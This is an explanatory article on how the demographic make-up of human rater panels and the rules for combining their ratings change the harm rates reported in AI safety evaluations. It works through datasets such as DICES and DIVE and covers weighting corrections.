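# How the composition and weighting of human rater panels change measured harm rates in AI safety evaluations

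## From individual ratings to a reported harm rate

AI developers and researchers often measure harm by showing people a model's outputs and asking whether each one is safe. The percentage of "unsafe" ratings is reported as a harm rate, which readers can use to compare models or versions of the same model. People disagree about what counts as harmful, partly along gender, ethnic, political and other social lines, so the harm rate depends on who rated the outputs and how their ratings were combined.

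A rater panel is the set of people whose ratings of a collection of outputs go into one result. An item is a single output, or a whole conversation if that is what the panel rates. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes raters in this role as "measurement instruments" because they assess outputs without using the model themselves. The comparison is limited because two attentive raters may disagree about the same chatbot answer.

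### The rating task

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters read a chatbot conversation and answer safety questions about it with "No", "Yes" or "Unsure". If a rater answered "Yes" to any question, that person's rating counted as unsafe. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a finer scale in *PluriHarms*, asking people to score user prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Raters saw a question about today's weather in Seattle as the example of a 0 and a request for help with trafficking children across borders as the example of a 100, and they used their own values to score prompts in between.

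To calculate a harm rate from graded ratings, evaluators must decide which ratings count as unsafe. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected answers on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and made a binary version of their toxicity data by leaving out the neutral answers. Splitting the scale differently would have given a different share of toxic ratings from the same people.

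Panels also differ in how much of the material each person sees. All 100 of Li and colleagues' raters judged all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. Ali and colleagues' 1,095 raters each judged five of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, so each pair had about three raters on average. Even with so few raters per pair, the ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, counting differences as small as one point on the scale.

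### Labels and rates

Suppose ten people rate one item, and six call it unsafe while four call it safe. An evaluator can keep the proportions as a soft label, written as (0.6, 0.4) in the notation of Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*. The evaluator can also record only the majority answer, "unsafe", as a hard label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says that hard labels are more common and that the standard way to produce them is majority or plurality voting, with or without weights.

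Majority voting needs a rule for ties. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) defines majority vote so that half the votes are enough for a positive label. A 5–5 split therefore counts as unsafe if "unsafe" is the positive class. A rule requiring more than half would leave the same item out of the unsafe count. Ties on a yes-or-no question are impossible with three raters but possible with the ten per item that *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used to check its multilingual safety benchmark.

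Soft and hard labels lead to two different harm rates. The average harm rate is the mean, across all items, of the share of ratings that say "unsafe". The verdict harm rate is the share of items whose hard label is "unsafe". If every item received the 6–4 vote above, the average harm rate would be 60% and the verdict harm rate would be 100%. If every vote were 4–6 instead, the rates would be 40% and 0%.

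To illustrate both rates, suppose a school asks six students and four teachers to each rate the same four chatbot answers.

| Item | Unsafe ratings from 6 students | Unsafe ratings from 4 teachers | Soft label (unsafe, safe) | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | unsafe |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | unsafe |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | (0.3, 0.7) | safe |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | (0.0, 1.0) | safe |

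The average harm rate is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.0) / 4, or 40%. Two of the four items have the hard label "unsafe", so the verdict harm rate is 50%. Both rates are correct summaries of the same forty ratings, but the first is the average share of "unsafe" ratings per item, and the second is the share of items labeled "unsafe".

Most AI safety benchmarks report a proportion of yes-or-no outcomes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) use such a proportion as their main or only metric. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, shows one way to get from raters' labels to a score of this kind. Three people labelled each sampled prompt and response as violating or nonviolating, and the majority decided, so a 2–1 vote counted the same as a 3–0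 vote. MLCommons used the resulting labels to tune automatic evaluators. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that these evaluators judge unsafe.

The rule for combining raters' judgements can change the harm rate substantially. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study that provokes AI agents into harmful behaviour, reports results from two judges under several rules. The judges are AI models, but the counting would work the same way with people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, the harm rate is 19.6% if both judges must find harm and 50.0% if either one is enough. The judges' individual rates are 46.0% and 23.6%, which average 34.8%. The rule also changes the gap between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 16.8 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's when one judge is enough, and 1.6 points higher when both must agree.

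### How the make-up of the panel enters the rate

When everyone rates every item, the ratings form a full grid, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. The average over a full grid is the same whether one averages down the columns first or along the rows first. The average harm rate is therefore also the mean of the raters' personal rates, a personal rate being the share of items that one rater calls unsafe. Sorting the raters into groups gives the basic identity:

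average harm rate = sum over groups of (panel share × group rate)

The panel share is the group's fraction of the raters, and the group rate is the average harm rate from that group's ratings alone. In the school, students gave 12 unsafe ratings out of 24 and teachers gave 4 out of 16, so the group rates are 50% and 25%. The identity gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%, as before. Population statistics has long used the same sum. For instance, *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* expresses the survival of a whole population as the sum over all ages of the survival at each age times that age's share.

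Now let the shares change while the group rates stay as they are. Subtracting the old sum from the new one leaves:

change in average harm rate = sum over groups of (change in share × group rate)

With equal numbers of students and teachers, the school's rate would change by −0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 25%, or −2.5 points, from 40% to 37.5%. Because shares add up to one, the changes in share add up to zero, so any amount of reported harm common to all groups cancels out. With two groups, the change in the overall rate is the change in one group's share times the difference between that group's rate and the other's.

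Because panel shares are never negative and sum to one, the average harm rate is a weighted average of the group rates and must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. No mixture of students and teachers can bring the school's figure below 25% or above 50%. Anyone who doubts a panel's mix can therefore start by checking how far apart the group rates are. If they lie three points apart, changing the shares can't move the result by more than three points, and the mix matters little in practice. These bounds hold only for the grouping in use, however. Splitting the students by age might reveal rates of 60% and 40%, which would widen the possible range to 25% to 60%.

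A group's harm rate depends on the items as well as the raters. Li and colleagues deliberately filled their benchmark with ambiguous cases, aiming to draw 64% of the prompts from the three middle steps of an eleven-step harm scale and only 2% from its two ends. They found that raters disagreed more at the middle and upper-middle steps. The panel's composition can probably affect the results of such a benchmark more than those of one full of clear cases, on which every group gives the same answer.

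Two panels usually differ in their group rates as well as their group shares. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the effects of these two differences, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the formula. The first part multiplies each group's difference in share by the average of its two rates. The second multiplies each group's difference in rate by the average of its two shares. If the school later recruits a new panel, half students and half teachers, and the new students rate 54% of the answers unsafe while the new teachers stay at 25%, the average harm rate is 39.5%, half a point lower than before. Kitagawa's method splits this drop into −2.7 points from the changed mix and +2.2 points from stricter students. When the group rates do not change, the second part is zero and only the composition formula remains.

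Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the shares and the rates, not individual records. The same is true of the identity. If an evaluator publishes each group's share and rate, any reader can recompute the average harm rate for another mix of people without seeing individual raters' answers.

This calculation can go wrong when some raters don't rate every item. Suppose 90% of students and 90% of teachers call one item unsafe, and 10% of each group call a second item unsafe. Students supply 80 of the 100 ratings on the first item and 20 of the 100 on the second, and teachers supply the rest. Pooled over both items, the students' rate is 74% and the teachers' is 26%, even though the groups agree on each item, because students mostly rated the first item and teachers the second. Putting those figures into the identity gives a rate of 64.4% for a panel with 80% students,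 but the correct rate is 50% for any mix. Sparse designs therefore need either item-by-item comparisons or random assignment of items, with enough ratings to even out chance differences in which items each group rates.

### Two meanings of fairness

When researchers try to combine ratings fairly, "fairness" can mean fairness to the raters or to the people the items are about. Fairness to raters means giving each group its due weight in the result, however many of its members are on the panel. For the people the items are about, it means that content about one group should not be labeled "unsafe" more readily than content about another. Ueda and colleagues make this distinction in terms of the attributes of voters and the attributes of the task. As an example of work on task attributes, they cite research on predictions of reoffending, where the concern was that raters might assign some defendants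 too high a risk because of their race or gender.

Singer and colleagues also work on the task side, where they measure unfairness with the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between the rates at which two classes of items receive a positive label. If a panel finds 30% of answers about one religion unsafe and 18% of answers about another, the gap is 12 percentage points. A panel that gives every group of raters its due weight can still have a gap, and a panel drawn from a single group could have none. A gap does not necessarily mean that raters are prejudiced. Singer and colleagues prove that a rater who applies the same standard to every item can still produce one, because the content may differ between the two classes.

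The weight of rater groups is the main subject from here on.

### What a balanced panel would have found

To decide how much weight each group of raters is due, an evaluator needs a target population, the mix of people whose judgement the evaluation should report. Ueda and colleagues write this mix as p(a), where a is an attribute of the rater. In their example, if the ideal group has equal numbers of students and teachers, p(a) is 0.5 for each. The true soft label of an item is the vote split that a sufficiently large panel with the target mix would produce.

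Nobody observes the balanced panel, because crowdsourcing recruiters take the people they can get and it is hard to assemble a balanced group for every one of many items. Ueda and colleagues therefore estimate how a balanced panel would have rated each item from the ratings and attributes of an unbalanced one. They define the true label relative to p(a), the distribution of attributes in the target population, which the evaluator has to supply. A different target gives a different true label for the same item, and collecting more ratings cannot settle which target is right. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to state whose values inform their judgements of harm, and for a human panel the target population is a large part of that statement.

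For the school, the identity gave an estimate of 37.5% with equal shares. That estimate uses four teachers to represent all teachers. If one of them changed a single rating, the teachers' group rate would move by 6.25 points and the balanced estimate by about 3.1, while the plain average of the panel would move by 2.5. Correcting for imbalance therefore makes the result depend more on the people who are underrepresented on the panel. Ueda and colleagues test three corrections, which they call fairness options: sample weighting, data splitting and GroupAnno.

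## How far harm ratings differ between groups of raters

A panel's mix affects the measured harm rate more when the groups' rates are further apart. Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item, which is too few to measure those gaps well. A few research teams have therefore recruited much larger panels, in which dozens of people from different groups judge the same material.

### Chatbot conversations in DICES

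Aroyo and colleagues drew the conversations for DICES from a collection of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judge the chatbot's final reply. In the smaller set, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. A quality check left 104 raters and 36,400 ratings. In the larger set, DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations, and every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

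Raters of DICES-350, the smaller set, answered 16 safety questions about each conversation: eight on harmful content, four on unfair bias, two on policy violations such as promoting a product, and one each on misinformation and political affiliation. The larger set had 24 questions. A person's overall rating was unsafe if any answer was "Yes", unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe if every answer was "No". In DICES-350, just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

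Because a single "Yes" makes the whole rating unsafe, small differences in how often raters answer "Yes" can produce large differences in how often they rate conversations unsafe. If answers to the 16 questions were independent, a rater with a 2.5% chance of answering "Yes" to each would rate about 33% of conversations unsafe, and a rater with a 3.5% chance would rate about 43% unsafe. Real answers are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but a ten-point gap between two groups need not mean that they see harm very differently.

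The 33% does not show how often the chatbot gave unsafe responses in ordinary use, because Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations so that about half already had an "unsafe" label from earlier work. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, since every rater in DICES-350 judged the same conversations.

### Race and topic in the 350 conversations

In DICES-350, Asian raters called 39.1% of conversations unsafe and White raters 28.7%. The remaining raters (23 Black, 22 Latine and 13 multiracial) had a pooled rate of 33.9%. Weighted by panel share, the three rates average 33.7%, consistent with the overall rate of about a third. Changing the mix of these three groups could move the average only between 28.7% and 39.1%. Shifting 10 percentage points of panel share from White to Asian raters would raise it by about one point.

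The groups are small, with 21 Asian raters and 25 White raters, so each Asian rater supplies almost 5% of the Asian group's ratings. Replacing one of them with a rater whose harm rate is 40 percentage points higher would raise the group's rate by nearly two points.

A mixed-effects logistic regression tests the gap while allowing for differences in how strict raters are and how bad conversations are. Its coefficients are differences in log-odds. For White raters compared with Asian raters, the coefficient is −1.05 (standard error 0.47, p = 0.025), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe rating by about 0.35. For the pooled group, it is −0.73 (standard error 0.38, p = 0.059). Neither gender nor age has a clear effect. The coefficient for men compared with women is −0.03 (p = 0.85). Compared with millennials, the coefficients are −0.12 for Generation Z (p = 0.67) and +0.08 for Generation X and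 older (p = 0.78).

The gap of −1.05 between White and Asian raters applies only to conversations about gender and sexuality, which make up 14% of the total, because the model lets the effect of race vary by topic and uses that topic as the baseline. On health the model adds 0.68 for White raters (p = 0.076), which shrinks the gap to −0.37. For the pooled group it adds 0.57 on miscellaneous conversations (p = 0.013) and 0.47 on political ones (p = 0.062), leaving gaps of −0.16 and −0.26. This suggests that the topics in a test set affect how much the panel's racial mix matters, but the evidence for any particular topic is weak. With three racial groups and seven topics there are twelve such adjustments, and if none of them were real, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time.

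The regression also seems to use only part of the data. Its AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better, is 9,716.9. Simply giving every rating the same one-in-three chance of being unsafe would produce an AIC of about 46,000 on 36,400 ratings, and no model could plausibly improve on that so much when raters disagree this often. A second measure, the BIC, is 9,933.2. The difference between the two depends only on the number of parameters k and the number of ratings n:

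BIC − AIC = k × (ln n − 2)

The model's equation implies 30 parameters (28 coefficients and two variances). Solving for n gives almost exactly 10,000, so the regression very probably used a sample of 10,000 ratings. Using all the available ratings would make the estimates somewhat more precise, but it would not add any Asian or White raters, and the number of raters is the main limit on comparing groups.

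### Combinations of attributes

Pooling Black, Latine and multiracial raters can hide sharp disagreements. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from DICES-350. A person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the person returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. Raters from Generation X and older called it unsafe more often than Generation Z raters (67% and 55%), and women did so more often than men (61% and 55%).

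Most Black raters rated this conversation "unsafe", but fewer than half of White raters did. A panel drawn only from these two groups would lose its "unsafe" majority once White raters made up a little under 60% of it. However, this single conversation was picked to illustrate disagreement. With about two dozen raters in each group, chance alone would produce gaps this wide on a few of the 350 conversations.

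To look for patterns across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues combined both DICES sets, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 pairs of a rater and a conversation. They fitted a series of Bayesian multilevel models. Each model assumes that a rater's answer comes from a hidden score:

score = rater's strictness + conversation's effect + effects of the rater's groups + chance

Two cut-off points divide the scores into safe, unsure and unsafe. The model has separate terms for raters and conversations, so it does not treat one strict rater's 350 ratings as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that rater's group. Because the model is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible values for each effect, with probabilities attached, and Homan and colleagues report the probability that an effect is more than negligible. Their most detailed models also let race interact with gender,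 age and education, so being an Asian woman can have an effect beyond the separate effects of being Asian and being a woman.

With the other attributes held constant, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give a rating other than safe, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. This complicates the 39.1% for Asian raters in DICES-350, since that group includes both East Asian and South Asian raters. Giving "Asian" raters more weight could raise or lower the harm rate, depending on which Asian raters were on the panel.

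As experts' severity grades for a conversation went from benign to extreme, the estimated chance of a rater calling it unsafe rose from 20% to 53% among Indigenous raters, but by only 11 percentage points among White raters. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so this finding needs a larger sample. So does the estimate that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less had 3.12 times White raters' odds of calling a conversation unsafe, since its 95% interval (0.79 to 15.71) includes no difference. Homan and colleagues also found that models with and without interactions between attributes had roughly the same predictive power.

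### Testing whether disagreement follows group lines

People in the same group often disagree with each other. To find out whether they agree more with each other than with outsiders, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare two kinds of agreement. Agreement within a group is Krippendorff's alpha, defined as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Agreement across groups uses the same idea, but each pair of raters has one person from inside the group and one from outside. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

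index = agreement within the group / agreement with everyone else

A value of 1 means that group members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. Above 1, they agree more with each other, and below 1, they agree more with outsiders.

Ordinary significance tests do not apply because they assume independent observations, and here every rater judges many conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test, in which they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave the ratings unchanged, and recompute the index. Repeating this many times shows how often random groups of the same size produce a value as extreme as the observed one.

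In DICES-350, neither age nor gender produced a significant result. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters did, with an index of 1.139. When race was split by gender, White men had the highest index, 1.262, which was the only one that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. White women's index was 0.752, so the averages for White raters as a whole combine two quite different groups. Asian women had the lowest index, 0.540, which Prabhakaran and colleagues take as a sign that the group contains subgroups with more in common with outsiders than with each other. The contrast between East Asian and South Asian women in the multilevel models is a likely explanation, though the panel included only nine Asian women.

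The index measures agreement, not strictness, so it can't replace group rates. If two groups each called 30% of conversations unsafe but mostly objected to different ones, both would have high indices. Changing their shares of the panel would leave the average harm rate at 30% but change which conversations had high shares of unsafe votes. Strictness can still affect agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's cohesion to a strong preference for "safe", which these raters chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". In the panel as a whole, the ratio was about two to one.

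### Images, and harm to oneself or to others

Some combinations of gender, age and race in DICES have only two or four people, because the dataset's raters were not recruited in equal numbers for each combination. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, designed their DIVE dataset to avoid this. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, and 637 raters remained after attention checks. The team selected 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an AI-generated image, favouring pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. Each person rated the harmfulness of about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, and people from 20 to 30 of the combinations rated each pair.

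Rastogi and colleagues express group differences as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, so 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. The generational difference is statistically significant but too small to matter for most purposes.

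Small differences in scores can still change whether an image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated 100 draws of five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and compared each set's average score for each image with a threshold. They counted an image only if the group flagged it and the others did not in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the rest of the panel passed. White raters tended to pass images that others flagged, including 17 in the bias category. In each of the three categories (bias, sexually explicit content and violence), women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

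*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) compared this same panel's answers to two questions about each image: how harmful the raters found it themselves, and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives mean scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Group of raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
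| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The groups also differed less in these predictions than in their own ratings. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.39 to 0.19, and the gap between women and men from 0.21 to 0.08. An evaluator who asks people to predict others' reactions will therefore get a result that depends less on the panel's make-up, but that rests partly on guesses about what other people think.

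The differences between groups are apparently not confined to images of the raters' own group. Wang and colleagues tested whether the differences arose because women and people of colour saw more images of people like themselves. For each group, they had measured how much higher the scores for others were than the scores for oneself, and this gap was 0.155 points smaller among women than among men. After they removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images, it was still 0.140 points smaller. Removing 200 images about race or nationality also barely changed the comparison between White and non-White raters.

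### Different uses of the same scale

On a graded scale, two people may agree about which items are worse and still give different scores. Suppose two groups rank five replies in the same order, but one scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If a score of 2 or more counts as unsafe, the first group's rate is 60% and the second's is 40%. Part of a difference in group rates may therefore come from how the groups use the scale.

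Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two measures of how well a group's scores reflect severity. Both need a reference verdict, safe or unsafe, for every item. The first measure looks at whether each step up the scale means anything. If 20% of the items that a group scores 1 are unsafe according to the reference, 50% of those it scores 2 and 80% of those it scores 3, each step carries information. If the figures are 50%, 48% and 51%, the difference between a 1 and a 3 tells an evaluator almost nothing. The second measure asks whether the group separates safe from unsafe items at all. It is the sum, over all scores s, of

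(share of safe items scored below s) × (share of unsafe items scored exactly s)

This equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to the DIVE ratings, first using trained raters who followed written safety guidelines as the reference. Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure because their higher scores were a less reliable sign of greater severity. For example, the share of images that the trained raters called unsafe did not rise consistently across East Asian raters' scores of 1, 2 and 3. On the second measure, both groups distinguished safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did.

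The ranking changed when the reference came from the rest of the crowd. Groups of Black raters now did worst on both measures, although their ratings were the same as before. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss harms that historically marginalised groups notice, whereas the written guidelines may cover them. A low score on these measures is therefore weak grounds for giving a group less weight, because it may reflect a real difference of opinion with whoever supplied the reference.

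Another analysis covered 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Measured against the rest of the crowd, groups for whom religion was important had less informative steps on the rating scale, and raters aged 18 to 24 did best overall. The comparison did not include ethnicity, and a panel balanced by ethnicity, gender and age could still be unbalanced by religion.

### Experience, education, politics and country

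Most datasets record only a few attributes of their raters. PluriHarms, the set of user prompts scored for harm, records ten demographic attributes and 21 psychological measures for each rater. Li and colleagues analyzed these with lasso regression, which drops predictors that improve the model too little. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher harm scores. Male raters, liberal raters and those with more education gave lower scores. The regression dropped race, income, religiosity and sexual orientation.

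Li and colleagues found that race did affect ratings for particular kinds of harm. Prompts related to harming children raised scores more for some racial groups than for others, and political affiliation and sexual orientation had similar effects. These interactions were small, with coefficients of about 0.03, but an attribute that makes no difference on average may still matter for a test set that concentrates on one type of harm.

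A panel recruited in one country cannot show how harm ratings differ between countries. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, using a map of countries based on the World Values Survey, and fitted multilevel models to each dataset. In six of the eight, including DICES-990, cultural zone helped to predict ratings even after the models accounted for the available data on age, gender and ethnicity. DIVE was one of the two exceptions (p = 0.581).

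Saakyan and colleagues also counted the items that only one cultural group would call unsafe. They divided the map into four quadrants by whether a country's values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. From the votes on each item, they estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would call it unsafe. They then multiplied one quadrant's probability by the probabilities that most people in each of the other quadrants would call the item safe. They classed an item as culturally sensitive if this product was above 0.5. For instance, a post attacking the Catholic Church offended none of eight raters from one quadrant and all five from another. On those votes, the product for the second quadrant is about 0.98.

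By this measure, 130 of the 990 conversations in DICES-990 (13.1%) were culturally sensitive. Only the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant objected to 107 of them, and only the secular, self-expression quadrant objected to the other 23. Because the dataset covers only India and the United States, these quadrants are in effect the Indian and American raters. Counting only the sensitive conversations, replacing an American panel with an Indian one would add a net 84 unsafe verdicts, which would raise the verdict harm rate across all 990 by 8.5 points. The share of items classed as sensitive depends heavily on the cut-off, however, and across the datasets it was roughly 10% at 0.5 and about 3% at 0.7.

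### Where the findings conflict

Women gave higher harm scores than men in DIVE and PluriHarms, and Yu and colleagues report the same for toxicity in the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected. DICES-350 shows almost no overall gender difference, possibly because opposite differences within its panel's racial groups offset each other. In the multilevel models, White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same background, while East Asian women reported fewer.

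The findings on age are harder to reconcile. Age made almost no difference in DIVE and had no significant effect in the regression on DICES-350. Homan and colleagues found a strong effect in the combined DICES data, but they contradict themselves about its direction. They report in one passage that each older generation gives fewer safe ratings, and in another that younger raters are more likely to say "unsafe". Prabhakaran and colleagues found significant age patterns in D3, a dataset of 4,554 social media posts rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people from eight world regions. Raters aged 18 to 30 agreed more with each other than with outsiders, while those aged 30 to 50 agreed less. D3 has about forty times as many raters as DICES-350, which has only 28 millennials and 27 people from Generation X or older. DICES-350 may show no age effect simply because its panel was too small to detect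 one.

The studies measure partly different things about race. The 10.4-point gap between Asian and White raters is a raw difference in rates. Homan and colleagues estimate the effect of race with other attributes held constant, and Li and colleagues test whether race improves a prediction that already uses education, politics and experience of toxicity. Race could show no effect in either of these analyses and still be related to a panel's harm rate. If the White raters on a panel are less strict because they are older or more educated, having more of them will still lower the average harm rate. Evaluators can use the adjusted models to judge whether weighting by race is likely to work on the next panel, where the White raters may be younger or have less schooling.

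## Sample weighting and weighted majority voting

An evaluator who knows which group each rater belongs to can correct an unbalanced panel after collecting the ratings, by counting some of them for more than others. Sample weighting does this one item at a time. Ueda and colleagues give each rating the weight

weight = target share of the rater's group × ratings on the item / ratings on the item from that group

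In symbols, if rater i belongs to group a, and item j has n(j) ratings of which n(a, j) come from that group, then

w(i, j) = p(a) × n(j) / n(a, j)

In the school example, every item has six ratings from students and four from teachers. If the target is half students and half teachers, each student's rating has a weight of 0.5 × 10 / 6, or about 0.83, and each teacher's has a weight of 0.5 × 10 / 4, or 1.25. The six students together count as five ratings, and so do the four teachers, so the weights still add up to ten, the number of ratings on the item.

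Five students and two teachers called the first item unsafe. Their weights add up to 5 × 0.83 + 2 × 1.25, or about 6.67, so the weighted share of unsafe ratings is 66.7% instead of 70%. The weighted shares for the other three items are 54.2%, 29.2% and 0%. The average over the four items is 37.5%, which matches the result from the identity for equal shares.

### Post-stratification, one item at a time

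Survey researchers have used this kind of weight for decades. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) gives the example of surveys in which more women than men respond, so researchers have to weight the answers to match each gender's share of the population. In post-stratification, each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If women are 50% of the population and 60% of the respondents, each woman has a weight of 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, and each man 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25.

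Group a's share of the ratings on item j is n(a, j) / n(j). Ueda and colleagues' formula divides the target share p(a) by this share, so sample weighting is post-stratification with the sample share recalculated for each item. When every rater rates every item, the sample share is the same for all items, and one set of weights works for the whole panel.

On sparse data, calculating weights for each item rather than once for the whole panel can matter a great deal. Suppose again that students supply 80 of the 100 ratings on one item and 20 of the 100 on another, and teachers supply the rest. Each group has given half of all the ratings, so panel-wide weights would all be 1 and would correct nothing. If 90% of students and 50% of teachers call the first item unsafe, and 20% of both groups call the second unsafe, the unweighted harm rates are 82% and 20%, which average 51%. With item-by-item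 weights, each student's rating of the first item counts 0.625 and each teacher's counts 2.5. This lowers the first item's harm rate to 70% and the average to 45%, the same as a balanced panel would have given.

Weighted majority voting is sample weighting applied to plain vote shares. Ueda and colleagues use "majority voting" to mean a method that outputs the proportion of votes for each class, not a single winner. The weighted version outputs the weighted proportions, so the 66.7% above is its result for the school's first item. They use a separate name because the same weights can also go into more complex models that estimate how reliable each rater is.

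### Why the weighted estimate is unbiased

Ueda and colleagues prove that weighted majority voting gives an unbiased estimate of the balanced panel's soft label. The estimate from any one panel may be wrong, but the average over many similarly recruited panels would be right. For the proof, they assume that each group has its own true vote split on each item. For example, if 60% of all students and 20% of all teachers would call an answer unsafe, each student on the panel has a 60% chance of doing so and each teacher a 20% chance.

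Take one item with n ratings, n(a) of them from group a, and let z(a) be the proportion of the whole group that would call it unsafe. The expected number of unsafe ratings from the group is n(a) × z(a). Each of them counts p(a) × n / n(a), so the group's expected contribution is

n(a) × z(a) × p(a) × n / n(a) = n × p(a) × z(a)

The number of raters from the group cancels out. The sum over all groups, divided by n, is the sum of p(a) × z(a), which is also the expected result from a panel with the target mix. For the answer above, the expected result is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%, whether the panel has six students and four teachers or nine students and one teacher. Without weights, the first panel would average 44% and the second 56%.

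Ueda and colleagues write out the proof for two groups because they consider only attributes with two values, but the cancellation happens within each group, so the proof works for any number of groups. The raters don't have to answer independently, because expected values add up even when answers are correlated. The average harm rate is also unbiased, since it is the mean of the items' weighted shares. The verdict harm rate can be biased, because it depends on which side of a cut-off each share falls.

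The proof requires at least one rating of the item from every group in the target population, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. It also requires the panel's raters to be typical of their groups. For example, a student who signs up to rate chatbot answers must be as likely to call an answer unsafe as a student picked at random from the whole school.

### Reweighting the DICES-350 panel

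The published group rates for DICES-350 show how much weighting can change a real harm rate. The rates were 39.1% for Asian raters, 28.7% for White raters and 33.9% for the rest. Because every rater judged every conversation, reweighting the individual ratings gives the same average harm rate as averaging these three rates, weighted by each group's new share of the panel.

| Panel | Asian | White | Other | Average harm rate |
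|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual panel, unweighted | 20.2% | 24.0% | 55.8% | 33.7% |
| Hypothetical panel, unweighted | 10% | 80% | 10% | 30.3% |
| Either panel, weighted to equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.9% |

The panel in the middle row is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that its members would rate as their groups did in DICES. Weighting the panel to equal group shares would give each White rater a weight of 0.42 and every other rater a weight of 3.33. The harm rate would rise from 30.3% to 33.9%.

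Weighting the actual panel so that Asian raters, White raters and all other raters have equal shares raises its harm rate by only 0.2 points, although the weights are far from 1. Each Asian rater counts as 1.65 raters, each White rater as 1.39 and each other rater as 0.60. The other raters' harm rate of 33.9% is exactly halfway between the Asian and White rates, so moving weight from them to one of these groups raises the panel's rate almost as much as moving weight to the other lowers it. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the size of the weights how far the harm rate will move.

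Weighting can change the unsafe share for a single conversation much more than it changes the average. On the actual panel, 58.7% of raters called the conversation about "the lynching tree" unsafe. On a hypothetical panel with 80% White raters, 10% Black raters and 10% from the remaining groups, the share would be about 42%, because White raters called it unsafe much less often than other raters. Weighting such a panel back to the DICES mix would raise the share by more than 16 points.

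### When volunteers differ from the rest of their group

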